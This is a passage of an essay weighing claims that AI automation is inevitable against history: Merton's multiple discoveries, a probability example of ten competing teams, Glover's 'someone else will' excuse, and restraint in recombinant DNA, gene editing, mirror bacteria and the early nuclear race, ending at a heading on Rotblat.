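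Barnett and colleagues acknowledge that societies have held some technologies back. They say Americans could restrict nuclear power because coal, gas and dams do nearly the same job. Human cloning, they say, would take decades or centuries to give anyone an advantage, so one generation without it is weak evidence that societies can hold it back. Their claim therefore covers only technologies that offer quick and overwhelming economic or military gains and have no good substitute, which makes it narrower than the image of the stream suggests. They put nuclear weapons and AI in this class, AI because a machine could in principle do any task.

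"The future of AI is already written" also predicts that machines that replace workers will outcompete machines that assist them. For example, robots could clean a thousand rooms with nobody there, whereas a cleaner with a better vacuum still has to be in the room. The paper argues that the only real choice is whether to hasten full automation or wait for others to start it.

Unlike Verdon, "The future of AI is already written" does not treat its forecast as a reason to help bring about what it predicts. It argues separately, at the end, that full automation would be good because it would bring medical cures, longer lives and great wealth. This is the moral premise that Verdon could not get from physics, although the paper mentions the costs only to say that the benefits will probably exceed them.

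The essay ends with a job advertisement for readers who want to "help accelerate the inevitable". Mechanize gains if engineers believe that refusing the job would change nothing, and Luke Drago, in *Technocalvinism*, thinks this is why the company argues the point so hard. Drago has an interest too, as a co-founder of Workshop Labs, which is developing the kind of AI he recommends instead. Neither company's interests settle who is right about invention, because facts such as a telescope's need for lenses don't depend on them.

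### A century of lists

The argument from simultaneous invention dates back to at least 1922, when the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas asked whether inventions are inevitable and listed cases of parallel discovery (148 of them, according to AcaWiki's *Are Inventions Inevitable?*). They searched scientists' biographies, letters and notebooks for cases between 1420 and 1901, according to Kelly (2010). Five men claimed to have invented the steamboat, and at least six claimed to have brought electricity to the railway. Ogburn and Thomas wrote, "Given the railroad and electric motors, is not the electric railroad inevitable?"

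Robert Merton, a sociologist at Columbia University, went further in 1961. He had collected 264 such cases, which he called multiples. (Roughly) Daily's *Great minds think alike* (2025) quotes the writer Brian Potter, who gives the figure as 261. Merton proposed that all scientific discoveries are in principle multiples, and that those made by only one person are the ones that need special explanation. *Classics in Historiography of Science* gives the example of Henry Cavendish, many of whose discoveries remained unknown after his death until other people made them again. Barnett and colleagues quote Merton as their authority.

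The number of multiples on a list depends partly on how broadly its compilers define an invention. James Rumsey's steamboat moved by shooting water from the stern, while Robert Fulton's used paddle wheels. Counting both as "the steamboat" makes the steamboat look inevitable, but it gives no reason to think that either design was.

Merton's phrase "in principle" also makes his hypothesis hard to test. When only one person makes a discovery, a defender can still call it a multiple by saying that the others dropped the problem on hearing of the solution. That often happens, but if defenders can explain away every exception this way, no discovery could count against the hypothesis.

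### Counting the inventions that nobody repeated

The lists also don't show how common simultaneous invention is. Matt Clancy points out in *How common is independent discovery?* that they prove only that several people can have the same idea, because the compilers didn't count ideas that occurred to just one person. He reviewed studies that tried to count them.

In a 1966 survey of 1,947 academics, 63% had been beaten to publishing a result at least once in their careers. But only 1.2% had already been beaten on their current project, which suggests a risk of about 2.5% over a project's whole life. Structural biologists, who work out the shapes of proteins, deposit their models in a shared database before publishing, so researchers can see when two teams were working on the same protein. This happened with 2.9% of proteins. Disputes over who invented something first are much less common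 among patents. Between 1998 and 2014, the US patent office decided 1,329 of them, about 0.02% of the successful applications from a comparable period.

Clancy then asked what would happen if a researcher dropped an idea. If somebody else has a 2 to 3% chance of publishing it each year, there is a 54 to 67% chance that nobody does so for twenty years. On this estimate, most papers and patents contain work that nobody else would have published within that time.

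The estimate changes when people can see in advance that an idea will matter. In structural biology, the most popular group of related proteins attracted almost 50 times as many submissions as the typical group. If an important idea has a 10% chance of being published each year, it has a 12% chance of remaining unpublished after twenty years. This helps explain why surveys of significant new technologies found near-simultaneous invention in almost every case, as Lemley reports in *The Myth of the Sole Inventor*. Clancy concludes that the trunk of human knowledge is sturdy, but the position of its branches and twigs is largely accidental.

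Periods when scientists could not read each other's work give some support to this. During the First World War, the share of citations going to enemy scientists' papers fell by 85% from its prewar level, and the two sides' research topics drifted further apart each year. After the Cold War, the American mathematician Persi Diaconis took a problem that had stumped him for twenty years to a Soviet colleague and learned that Soviet mathematicians had done a great deal of work on such problems. Yet the sudden arrival of Soviet results does not seem to have transformed American mathematics, perhaps because Americans had already found the most important ones.

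Li, Lin and Wu (2025), in *Is Science Inevitable?*, looked for multiples on a much larger scale, in a database of more than 40 million journal articles. They used a measure of how far a paper displaces the work it builds on:

D = (i − j) / (i + j + k)

Here i is the number of later papers that cite only the new paper, j the number that cite both it and its references, and k the number that cite only the references. If 80 later papers cite only the new paper, 20 cite both and 50 cite only the references, D is 0.4. For each high-scoring paper, Li and colleagues found the reference with the most citations overall. They treated high-scoring papers that shared this reference as versions of one discovery.

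Li and colleagues found more large clusters than they would expect if researchers made discoveries independently of one another. The same pattern appeared in Merton's list and in a later list of 1,434 multiples. They take this as support for Merton's view that breakthroughs arise from their historical setting rather than from isolated genius.

Li and colleagues' method is weaker than the size of the database suggests, because two papers can displace the same predecessor without making the same discovery. One of their main examples also fails. They write that Rosalind Franklin and Raymond Gosling proposed the double-helix structure of DNA independently of James Watson and Francis Crick, but Watson had seen an X-ray photograph from Franklin's laboratory before he and Crick built their model. Li and colleagues also say that funding and infrastructure shape how and when breakthroughs happen,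 which limits their conclusion in a way that matters for restraint.

People can see that frontier AI will matter, so it is likely to have several inventors. *Artificial Intelligence and the New Science of Culture* (2026) adds deep learning, the method behind current AI, to the familiar list of simultaneous inventions, because several laboratories produced its main designs at nearly the same time. The evidence favours Barnett and colleagues on this point. It also indicates that the redundancy comes from the number of people trying.

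### Civilisations that never met

The evidence from isolated societies is harder to use, because few societies were isolated. The concept of zero, which Barnett and colleagues list among the things Spain shared with the Aztecs, came to Europe from India through the Arab world. Ideas travelled so widely across Asia, Europe and North Africa that the clearest comparison is between those regions and the Americas.

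That comparison shows both convergence and gaps. People in the Americas independently developed farming, cities, writing and metalwork. But Drago points out that the Aztecs knew about the wheel and put it on toys, never on carts. Some historians attribute this to a lack of animals to pull carts. Drago replies that people can push wheelbarrows, and that the Incas had llamas but loaded goods onto the animals' backs. He also mentions the ancient Greeks' geared device for tracking the heavens, which had no equal for well over a thousand years, and Roman concrete, which people forgot how to make for nearly two thousand years.

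A determinist can answer that wheels, gears and durable concrete eventually reached everyone. But the Spanish brought carts to Mexico, which shows that useful inventions spread, not that every society will invent them. A gap of a thousand years is also hard to reconcile with the claim that inventions follow quickly once they become possible.

### How many people have to be trying

Merton was more careful about inevitability than Barnett and colleagues. In *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science* (1963), he wrote that discoveries become "virtually inevitable" when the necessary knowledge and tools have accumulated and when enough investigators turn their attention to a problem. The technology tree covers only the first condition.

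Merton was worried about officials who wanted to save money by funding only one research team per problem. He observed that historians of multiple discoveries know who succeeded but usually not how many others tried and failed, so nobody knows how many scientists a problem needs. If officials kept reducing the number of scientists, he warned, the discovery might become "anything but inevitable", at least for a time. He was arguing against cutting research, but the same reasoning suggests that people who want to delay a discovery could try reducing the number of scientists working on it.

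A made-up example shows the difference between one team stopping and all of them slowing down. Suppose ten teams are trying to build something, and each has an independent 20% chance of success. The chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or 89%.

| What the teams do | Chance that at least one succeeds |
|---|---|
| All ten try, each with a 20% chance | 89% |
| One team withdraws | 87% |
| A common rule cuts every team's chance to 2% | 18% |
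| Nine teams obey the rule and one ignores it | 33% |

Any one team's withdrawal would make little difference. *Progression of the Inevitable*, an earlier version of Kelly's argument, reasons that if discoveries were inevitable, the people who make them should be interchangeable. The ten teams are interchangeable, but a rule that binds all of them still makes success unlikely. Simultaneous invention is therefore good evidence that one team's refusal won't stop a technology, but it gives little reason to think that a refusal by every team would also fail to stop it.

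The example assumes that a common rule can work, which opponents of restraint doubt. The last row partly supports their doubt, because a single defector nearly doubles the risk. Real teams are also less independent than the ten in the example. They hire each other's staff and read each other's papers, so a rule against publishing might slow all of them, and a leak might help all of them at once.

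### Eventually, and when

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave a more careful version of the inevitability claim in *The Future of Humanity* (2009). His technological completion conjecture is that if scientific and technological development does not effectively cease, people will obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide. The conjecture depends heavily on that condition, and it leaves open which devices will provide the capabilities, who will own the devices and when they will arrive.

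Bostrom's conjecture counts against some kinds of restraint. Other science would continue under a ban on AI alone, and cheaper chips or a better understanding of the brain might in time make AI easier to build in secret. If the chances in the example of the ten teams cover five years and everyone obeys the rule, the chance that somebody succeeds is 18% in the first five years but 55% over twenty. People who want a permanent prohibition would have to keep tightening it, but the conjecture is fully compatible with wanting ten more years of safety research.

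Even if full automation is inevitable, that implies little about when it will happen, as Erdil's own forecast shows. In a November 2026 debate that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel published as *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Erdil gave 2040 as his median estimate for full automation. A government that accepted both his essay and his forecast would probably have more than a decade to make decisions.

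Barnett and colleagues allow for such decisions. They write that it may be possible to delay a transformative technology or regulate its use, and that only forgoing it entirely seems beyond human power. In the earlier table's terms, they reject prohibition but accept that pacing, a pause or limits on use might work. This is hard to reconcile with their claim that the only real choice is between hastening automation and waiting for it.

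### Choosing what to build first

Barnett and colleagues argue that restraint fails, citing Catholic monarchs who censored the printing press, Britain's ban on exporting industrial machinery in the early nineteenth century, and the American government's attempt to control strong encryption in the 1990s. In each case the authorities tried to contain something that already existed. Encryption was especially hard to contain because anyone can copy software at almost no cost, whereas training a frontier model takes enormous numbers of specialised chips. Some attempts at containment also lasted a long time, as when China kept the secret of silk production from spreading west for several centuries, although foreigners would have paid a great deal for it.

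Drago objects that Barnett and colleagues change their claim midway. They first say that technologies appear almost spontaneously once they are possible, but later say this only of technologies with a decisive advantage. He adds that nobody could prove the second version wrong, because its defenders can say that any technology left unbuilt lacked a decisive advantage. Barnett and colleagues could answer this objection by naming the decisive technologies in advance, and they have named AI. But they set no deadline for their prediction about AI, so it could go unfulfilled indefinitely without being false.

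Drago's main argument is that people can choose the order in which they develop technologies. They can develop stronger defences, for example, without first developing stronger weapons. He cites renewable energy, as Buterin does with solar panels, and AI itself. Google published the research behind today's language models when keeping it secret might have been more profitable, and OpenAI began as a non-profit with a billion dollars from donors who expected no return. Drago thinks such choices brought advanced AI decades closer. If he is right, GPT-4 arrived two years after it became possible partly because of unusual decisions, so its timing is weak evidence that technologies generally arrive soon after they become possible.

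Drago wants engineers to build AI that helps people do their work instead of replacing them. He expects large demand for it, since most people would pay to keep their place in the economy, and he thinks frequent use by many customers would improve it quickly. In late 2025 he could point out that AI agents were still clumsy. A year later they often finished software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, which strengthens the argument about the thousand robots. Drago says that the chance to choose may not last, because people who have already lost their jobs can't buy tools to keep them. This gives his side a reason for haste too, much as Hughes's idea of technological momentum would suggest.

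The stakes are high even if full automation is certain. Earlier in 2025, in an article that Drago quotes, Barnett estimated the chance of human wages falling below what a person needs to survive at about one in three within 20 years and two in three within 100. Mechanize has replied that governments already redistribute income on a huge scale and that the wealth from automation would spread widely. Drago answers that states living on oil revenue often neglect their citizens because they don't need their citizens' labour or taxes. Whichever of them is right, the outcome depends on laws and on who owns the machines, which the technology tree does not determine.

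Another critic of the essay argues that history often turns on a few people. In September 1983 the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov judged that a warning of five incoming American missiles was false and did not report it as an attack. The episode shows how much one person can affect how a technology is used, but the missiles already existed, so it is poor evidence about whether people could have avoided building them. The critic's example of printing is more useful. Printers in China had movable type centuries before Johannes Gutenberg, but a script with thousands of characters made it far less convenient there than in Europe.

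A colleague of this critic replied that printing supports the opposite view, because type did spread in the end and computers now set Chinese as easily as English. He thinks automation is inevitable, but that people can decide who owns it and who benefits. He also mentions the submarine that Cornelius Drebbel built in 1620, almost two centuries before submarines fought in wars. These examples are good reasons to expect that useful technologies will eventually be used. But the delay can be long, and two centuries would be ample time for alignment research.

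### "If I don't, someone else will"

An engineer who accepts the essay's argument might take a job at Mechanize with a clear conscience, reasoning that somebody else would do the work anyway. The British philosopher Jonathan Glover examined this excuse in "It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It" (1975), using the case of a scientist who takes a job developing chemical and biological weapons. Glover judged actions largely by their consequences, so he could not dismiss the excuse just because it sounds shabby.

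Glover imagined a hundred armed bandits who enter a village and each take one villager's lunch of a hundred beans. They feel guilty, so on the next raid each bandit takes a single bean from every bowl. No bandit now does any villager noticeable harm, yet the villagers go just as hungry. Glover concluded that each bandit is responsible for his share of the harm, even though no one could detect it in any single bowl.

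The ten teams are in a similar position. One team's withdrawal lowers the chance of success by less than three percentage points, but even that small a reduction matters a great deal if what they are building might kill millions of people. If every team reasons that its own contribution is too small to matter, all ten continue.

Glover's scientist differs from the bandits because another chemist may be waiting to take the job and do exactly the same work. In AI, exact replacements are scarce. Drago cites reports that Meta offered one researcher $1 billion, then about $1.5 billion when the researcher refused. A company would not bid so high if it believed someone else would do just as well. Most engineers are easier to replace, but even their refusal may delay a project, and timing matters to everyone in this dispute.

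Another problem with the excuse is that if being replaceable removes blame, it should also remove credit. Yet Bell Telephone and Western Union, which owned the rights to Gray's version, spent millions of dollars in a legal dispute over an invention that either Bell or Gray could have supplied. Barnett and colleagues want to speed up automation because cures would come sooner. If they take credit for that, they must also accept responsibility for any harm that comes sooner as a result.

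Drago compares "the incentives made me do it" with "I was just following orders". The comparison is harsh, because many people who work on AI sincerely think they are doing good. They may be right, but then they can defend the work as worth doing and don't need an excuse that relies on predicting what others will do.

### Predictions that help themselves come true

Carlyle thought that fatalists gave away their own power to act. Merton described how this can happen in a 1948 essay. He imagined a sound bank in 1932 that fails because of a false rumour that it is about to fail. Depositors believe the rumour and rush to withdraw their money, and no bank keeps enough cash to pay everyone at once. New World Encyclopedia's *Robert K. Merton* credits him with the phrase "self-fulfilling prophecy", which here means a false belief that comes true because people act on it.

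Merton also gave the example of two countries that believe war between them is inevitable. Each arms itself for defence and sees the other's weapons as a threat, and these preparations help to cause the war. Similarly, a government that expects its rivals to build superintelligence whatever it does has less reason to negotiate and more reason to build first. Its rivals see it building and draw the same conclusion. Investors and engineers who expect full automation put their money and careers into it, which brings it closer.

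Drago thinks the founders of Mechanize reveal their own doubts by recruiting, just as Karl Marx called for a revolution he considered certain. This is unfair, since people can reasonably work to hasten something they believe will happen anyway. But recruiting does make their prediction hard to judge. If full automation arrives in 2040, nobody will be able to tell how much of the speed was due to the technology tree and how much to people who had read that automation was inevitable.

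Confidence cannot make an unworkable machine work, but expectations do affect how soon people build something and how many join in. Merton noted that institutions can stop a self-fulfilling prophecy. American bank failures became rare after the federal government began to insure deposits, which meant depositors no longer had to guess what the others would do. Companies and governments that wanted to slow AI together would need a similar assurance, such as inspections that let each of them see whether the others had slowed down.

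## Recombinant DNA and human gene editing: research that scientists halted

In July 1974 a group of biologists halted certain experiments, their own and everyone else's, without inspections or any law. The experiments involved recombinant DNA, which scientists make by joining DNA from different organisms. Three years earlier Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, had been preparing to join bacterial genes to SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters. *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (Fredrickson, 1991) describes how the microbiologist Robert Pollack telephoned Berg to object. Pollack feared that the virus's genes could end up in *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Berg consulted colleagues and postponed the experiment.

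By the summer of 1973 other researchers had put a working gene for antibiotic resistance into *E. coli*, using a method that seemed able to combine DNA from almost any two organisms. Scientists who heard about the method at a conference wrote to the US National Academy of Sciences, which asked Berg for advice.

*Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1974) asked scientists worldwide to put off two types of experiment until someone had assessed the hazards. The first would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or a new ability to make toxins. The second would link DNA from animal viruses, including those that cause cancer, to DNA that copies itself inside bacteria. The eleven signatories admitted that they were acting on "potential rather than demonstrated risk" and that some worthwhile science would have to wait.

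The National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* calls the recombinant DNA moratorium the first voluntary one in the history of science, and reports that many scientists protested but everyone complied. (Time's *Doomsday* mentions a partial precedent from 1939, when a few physicists asked colleagues to stop publishing atomic data that might help Germany.) Roy Curtiss, a microbiologist in Alabama, sent hundreds of colleagues a 16-page memorandum promising to stop experiments he had already begun and arguing for tighter limits.

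### Asilomar and the rules that followed

In February 1975 about 150 scientists met at the Asilomar conference centre in California to decide whether to end the moratorium. Fredrickson, who later issued the US government's rules on this research, describes deep disagreement. James Watson, co-discoverer of DNA's structure, had signed the 1974 letter but now wanted the pause to end without detailed restrictions. Andrew Lewis, a virologist, wrote a lone minority report asking for stricter treatment of animal viruses. On the third evening Roger Dworkin, a law professor, explained how courts might hold scientists liable for injuries. *The Asilomar Conference* (Grace, 2015) reports that his talk frightened the audience and encouraged them to agree on recommendations the next day. They voted overwhelmingly that work should proceed with safeguards and that "the pause is over". Four or five people,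 including Watson, opposed the final statement.

They agreed that containment should match the estimated risk, and that the rules should start strict and change with the evidence. *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975) defined four levels of containment. For minimal-risk experiments, workers had to wear laboratory coats and could not eat, drink or smoke at the bench. Low-risk work also required a ban on pipetting by mouth, and safety cabinets for anything likely to produce a fine spray. For moderate-risk work, laboratories had to keep their air pressure lower than outside and use bacteria that grew poorly outside the laboratory. High-risk laboratories needed airlocks, showers and treatment of everything that left the building.

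The scientists also agreed that nobody should yet do certain experiments, including copying DNA from highly dangerous microbes, copying toxin genes, and growing more than ten litres of bacteria that made a harmful product.

The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funded most American research of this kind, turned the recommendations into guidelines in June 1976. The guidelines combined four levels of physical containment with three levels of biological containment. At the second biological level, researchers had to use *E. coli* so weakened that only about one cell in 100 million would survive outside the laboratory. Scale worried people partly because ten litres of dense culture can hold some ten trillion bacteria, of which about 100,000 would survive even at that rate.

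The NIH later loosened the rules, as the scientists had hoped, which offers some reassurance to people who fear that a temporary restriction will become permanent. *The NIH Recombinant DNA Guidelines* (Johnson, 1982) dates the first revision to December 1978. In January 1980 the NIH lowered the requirements for many experiments with *E. coli* K-12, the strain used in about 80% of studies, and in July 1981 it exempted research with that strain. In April 1981 David Baltimore, a signatory of the 1974 letter, and a colleague proposed making the guidelines voluntary, but in February 1982 the NIH's advisory committee voted 17 to 3 for a version that kept them mandatory for institutions with NIH funding.

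### Why scientists complied, and what the delay cost

Nobody enforced the moratorium. Grace attributes the compliance to informal pressure in a field whose leading figures had signed the letter. The signers had also asked for little, partly to make agreement more likely. Researchers who broke the later guidelines could lose their grants. Companies were free to ignore the guidelines but followed them, often more carefully than universities did, because they had strong incentives to be safe and more money to spend on safety.

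Scientists also wanted to keep outsiders from writing the rules. Members of Congress proposed bills ranging from laboratory licences to a complete halt. Johnson reports that none of these bills reached a vote in either house, though several states and towns passed their own ordinances.

The moratorium lasted seven months. The rules that replaced it probably delayed research longer, because many experiments now needed secure laboratories that few institutions had, and the NIH did not relax the rules much until the end of 1978. The rules made laboratories safer and increased public trust in biologists, but they do not seem to have prevented a disaster. Berg (2004), in *Asilomar and recombinant DNA*, wrote that scientists had done hundreds of millions of such experiments without one documented hazard to public health.

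A precaution can make sense even if the danger turns out not to exist. Critics can fairly call this a false alarm, but in 1974 nobody had the evidence that later reassured everyone. Whether the precautions would have worked against a real danger is less certain. Grace points out that the weakened bacteria were hardier than their designers believed. She also imagines organisms that escape about once a month, and safety rules that halve the chance of escape. If the organisms cause a brief stomach ache, the rules halve the harm, but if a single escape would destroy civilisation, the rules only delay that by about a month.

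The argument that delaying research leads to more deaths came up too. At an earlier meeting on laboratory hazards, in January 1973, Francis Black of Yale said that people who believed in controlling cancer should accept some risk. He suggested that five or ten deaths might be acceptable given the lives that research could save. Watson replied that those who died could easily be people who had no connection to the experiments and no share in the fame. Black's reasoning is much like Andreessen's, except that Black gave a figure for the deaths the research might cause.

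Recombinant DNA is good evidence that the timing and form of a technology are not inevitable. Biologists stopped when the experiments were easy and exciting, and later did them under different conditions. The case offers little evidence about whether people can forgo a technology altogether, since hardly anyone at Asilomar wanted to give this one up.

### The people outside the room

Some contemporaries objected that scientists had no right to settle the matter among themselves. During the conference, a group called Science for the People, which included molecular biologists, circulated a letter asking for the moratorium to continue until the public had a say. The participants never formally discussed the letter. Senator Edward Kennedy later complained that the scientists were making public policy and "making it in private". Sixteen journalists did attend the conference, but only as observers.

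Sheila Jasanoff, a Harvard professor of science and technology studies, and two colleagues developed this criticism in *CRISPR Democracy*, published in Issues in Science and Technology. They argue that experts at Asilomar reduced a large question to the risks they understood best, mainly the escape of microbes. The organisers left out ethics and biological weapons, invited nobody from the developing world, and did not consider the deliberate release of modified organisms. Farmers, ecologists and consumers later fought over these subjects when companies began selling genetically modified crops. According to *Viewing Asilomar from the Global South*, published by the Gerald R. Ford School of Public Policy, some countries imposed their own moratoria and bans on certain biotechnologies, while Western scientists dismissed their concerns.

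Berg defends the narrow agenda on the grounds that these issues were still far off in 1975 and the planned experiments were urgent. He also thinks it helped the meeting succeed. He is probably right about that, but it limits what the success proves. People whose careers depend on a technology can agree fairly easily on how to handle it safely, but they are less likely to ask whether anyone should pursue it. Grace doubts that this group would have shut down a large area of research because it suspected moderate danger.

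Public involvement could pause research without ending it. The city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, home of Harvard and MIT, temporarily banned some recombinant DNA research and appointed a review board made up mostly of non-scientists, which let the work resume under safeguards.

### Heritable gene editing

The organisers of Asilomar also excluded the subject of human genetic engineering. It had been central to the debate in the early 1970s, according to *Shifting Values and Shifting Risks*, but faded as people worried more about escaped microbes. It returned in the 2010s with CRISPR, a cheap and fairly precise way to change DNA. Doctors can edit cells in a patient's body without affecting anyone else. But a child born from an edited embryo can pass the change to later generations, which is why editing embryos is called heritable editing.

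Many scientists assumed that human gene editing would happen. The geneticist Craig Venter said that "the question is when, not if". Jasanoff and her colleagues reply that scientists who see it as inevitable take for granted an economic system that pushes discoveries towards the market, although people built that system through laws they could change.

In March 2015 Berg, Baltimore and other scientists called for a moratorium on gene editing that would affect future generations. That December the organisers of an international summit in Washington, chaired by Baltimore, declared that it would be irresponsible to use such editing to start a pregnancy until researchers had resolved the questions of safety and effectiveness and society broadly agreed that the particular use was appropriate. They did not oppose laboratory research on embryos.

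He Jiankui, a Chinese biophysicist, went ahead anyway. In November 2018, just before a second summit in Hong Kong, he announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited. He had tried to disable CCR5, a gene for a protein that HIV uses to enter cells. The girls' father had HIV, but clinics could already safely prevent infection through sperm without editing embryos. Several foreign scientists had known of his plans and had not stopped him. A third edited child was born to another couple in 2019. That December, a court in Shenzhen sentenced He to three years in prison and fined him three million yuan for practising medicine illegally.

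The scientists' declaration failed to stop one determined man, He Jiankui, as the example of the ten teams would lead one to expect. But his announcement did not start a rush to copy him. In March 2019 Berg and 17 other scientists and ethicists from seven countries called in *Nature* for a global moratorium. They suggested a fixed period of perhaps five years, after which each country could allow particular uses if it first gave notice, consulted others and found broad support at home. Governments did not adopt this as a treaty, but many already had their own laws. A 2020 survey by the bioethicist Françoise Baylis and colleagues found that 75 countries prohibited heritable editing, five of them with possible exceptions, and none expressly permitted it. In 2021 China made it a crime to implant an edited embryo.

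The United States relies on an indirect ban. Since December 2015, Congress has used spending laws to bar the Food and Drug Administration from considering any trial that would start a pregnancy with an edited embryo. Private laboratory work remains legal in much of the country. In 2025 a San Francisco company called Preventive raised about $30 million from investors to study whether heritable editing can be made safe. In May 2025 three organisations representing gene-therapy researchers and companies asked for a ten-year international moratorium.

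Laboratory work has also moved closer to the clinic. *Scientists Concerned Latest Gene Editing of Human Embryos Could "Open the Floodgates"* (Tangermann, 2026) reported in June that Dieter Egli's team at Columbia University had edited two sites in single-cell human embryos with base editing, a gentler method intended to avoid the damage that CRISPR had caused in earlier attempts. The team did not start any pregnancies. Nucleus Genomics, a company that screens embryos for fertility patients, supported the research. Alexis Komor, a genome-editing researcher, thought Egli's team might have broken a "gentleman's agreement". Three months later, *This startup wants to prove gene-editing embryos is safe* (Stein, 2026) described Origin Genomics, a New York company that hopes to show that the benefits of correcting disease genes in embryos outweigh the risks.

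Heritable editing comes closer than recombinant DNA to testing whether people can forgo something they know how to do. Most have forgone it in the eight years since He showed that a pregnancy was possible. Barnett and colleagues could answer that the method offers no overwhelming advantage and has a good substitute, since most couples who carry a genetic disease can have their embryos screened and choose an unaffected one. That fairly explains why restraint has required little sacrifice, but it also means that nobody can be confident the restraint will last if editing becomes safe and companies promise parents more than screening can deliver.

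### Mirror bacteria

Biologists have since tried to stop the development of mirror bacteria before anyone can build them. Many of the molecules of life can take two mirror-image forms, like a left and a right hand, but living things use only one form of each. Proteins consist of left-handed amino acids, for example, while DNA contains right-handed sugars. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite forms throughout.

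In December 2024 Kate Adamala, a synthetic biologist, and 37 other scientists warned in the journal *Science* against creating mirror bacteria, whose molecules would be mirror images of those in ordinary bacteria. Immune systems recognise microbes partly by the shape of their molecules, so they might fail to detect or destroy a mirror bacterium. Viruses and other predators that keep ordinary bacteria in check might be unable to attack it. If it found enough food that has no left or right form, it could spread through people, animals and plants. The scientists thought building one was at least a decade away. They asked researchers not to try, and funders not to pay for it, unless strong evidence showed it would be safe. Adamala had been working towards a mirror cell herself but gave up the project.

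This directly challenges the claim about *whether* a technology gets built, but two years of abstaining from something nobody can yet make is weak evidence against that claim. The difficult decisions will be about the intermediate steps. Chemists want mirror-image proteins because the body breaks them down slowly, which could make them useful drugs. A mirror version of the ribosome, the machine that assembles proteins, would make them much easier to produce but would also bring a mirror bacterium closer. Still, restraint is easiest at this stage, while no company and few careers depend on the product.

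### What made restraint possible, and what AI lacks

Five conditions seem to have helped in these cases, though none had all of them in full.

| Condition | Recombinant DNA in 1974 | Heritable editing | Mirror bacteria | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Few laboratories | Yes | No, the tools are cheap | Yes | Few leaders, many followers |
| Shared funders | Yes, chiefly the NIH in America | Partly, but private money is growing | Mostly | No |
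| Visible work | Yes, through publication | Partly, since He hid his | Probably | Data centres are visible, research much less so |
| Modest profit | Yes, at first | Yes, so far | Yes | No |
| No military advantage | Widely assumed | Yes | Probably, since it could harm its user | No |

The military entry for 1974 needs a qualification, because the moratorium held among scientists who published their work, which is little evidence of what states did in secret. The Soviet Union sent scientists to Asilomar while its government was starting a secret weapons programme that would use the new genetics. *The Curious Incident of Crick in the Night-Time and Other Asilomar Enigmas* describes the possible use of recombinant DNA in weapons as one of the most significant and least studied aspects of the meeting.

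Profit also had mixed effects. Companies obeyed the NIH's guidelines, but Berg told Grace that the prospect of commercial products made people lose interest in banning the research. The astronomer Martin Rees suspects that an agreement like Asilomar's would be harder to reach today, because fields are larger and competition is more intense.

These comparisons support the objection that AI is a poor candidate for a similar halt. Frontier developers compete for enormous profits, governments want AI systems for war, and no single funder can cut off money to all the developers. The biologists could also resume their work in safer laboratories after seven months, whereas a long pause would require AI companies to stop improving their main product. Appeals to conscience are therefore unlikely to be enough to bring about a pause.

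But AI has substitutes for some of the helpful conditions listed in the table. Courts could make developers liable for harm, the prospect that frightened the scientists at Asilomar. A government could attach conditions to licences, much as the NIH did to grants. Because frontier AI requires large numbers of specialised chips, few developers can lead the field, and inspectors can count the chips. Some of the people who build frontier AI also now warn about its dangers. That advantage was missing in 2015, when Grace compared the two fields and found that eminent biologists had led efforts to reduce the dangers of their work, but AI researchers rarely did.

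The timing of the recombinant DNA pause would be harder to reproduce with AI. Berg and his colleagues acted when, by their own account, the new methods had no practical use, and Genentech, the first big company to exploit them, was founded a year after Asilomar. Any restraint on frontier AI now would come after investors have already put money into it.

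## Nuclear weapons: a race to build and agreements to stop

The biologists of 1974 paused experiments that few people then regarded as weapons research. Nuclear weapons are a harder case for restraint, because they offered a decisive military advantage and many governments wanted them. Barnett and colleagues put them in the same class as AI, among the technologies too valuable for humanity to forgo. Yet most countries that considered building nuclear weapons never did so, and the two with the largest arsenals accepted limits on them for decades.

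### The race against Germany

In December 1938 chemists in Berlin split the uranium atom, and within months physicists in several countries saw that the process might power a bomb. Jewish refugees from Hitler were among the first to warn the American and British governments. In 1939 Leo Szilard persuaded Albert Einstein to write to President Roosevelt. In Britain the following year, Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls calculated that a bomb would need only a small amount of uranium-235, the rare form that splits most easily. They argued that the best response to a German bomb would be to threaten retaliation with a similar one.

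The American programme, the Manhattan Project, moved from research to production in mid-1942. The historian Alex Wellerstein (2015) finds in *When did the Allies know there wasn't a German bomb?* that American scientists' fear of a German bomb peaked at the same time. In June 1942 Arthur Compton, who ran the project's Chicago laboratory, wrote that if the Germans knew what the Americans knew, "they should be dropping fission bombs on us in 1943". Compton had no intelligence about German work. He assumed that German physicists understood the possibilities as well as his own colleagues did, and he was right. But the Germans had decided that a bomb would take more effort than they could spare and that the Americans were very unlikely to succeed either, so they lowered the priority of their programme just as the United States raised its own.

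The Allies learned this slowly. By the end of 1943 British intelligence had concluded that the German work was making no real progress. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, replied that he could not treat this as final while any doubt remained. In February 1944 Henry Stimson, the Secretary of War, told members of Congress that the country was probably in a race, but by June he was describing the race in the past tense.

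In November 1944 the Alsos mission, a team of scientists and intelligence officers who followed the advancing troops, searched German scientists' papers in Strasbourg. Its scientific leader, Samuel Goudsmit, concluded that Germany had no bomb and was unlikely to get one in a reasonable time. The U.S. Army's *Alsos Mission seizes French government arsenal, September 1944* quotes his description, years later, of the papers as "irrefutable" evidence. According to Wellerstein, Goudsmit was less certain at the time, and Groves was not convinced until the Allies had seized the German scientists and their materials in the spring of 1945.

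Groves had reason to be careful, given what Hitler might have done with a bomb. But he wanted proof that there was no German bomb, and he could get it only once Germany was defeated. Anyone who demands such proof can keep arguing for the race long after the rival has dropped out. The project also helped to create a real rival. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American journals had stopped publishing work on fission, and he wrote to Stalin that this was a sign of a secret bomb programme.

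### Why Rotblat left and most stayed

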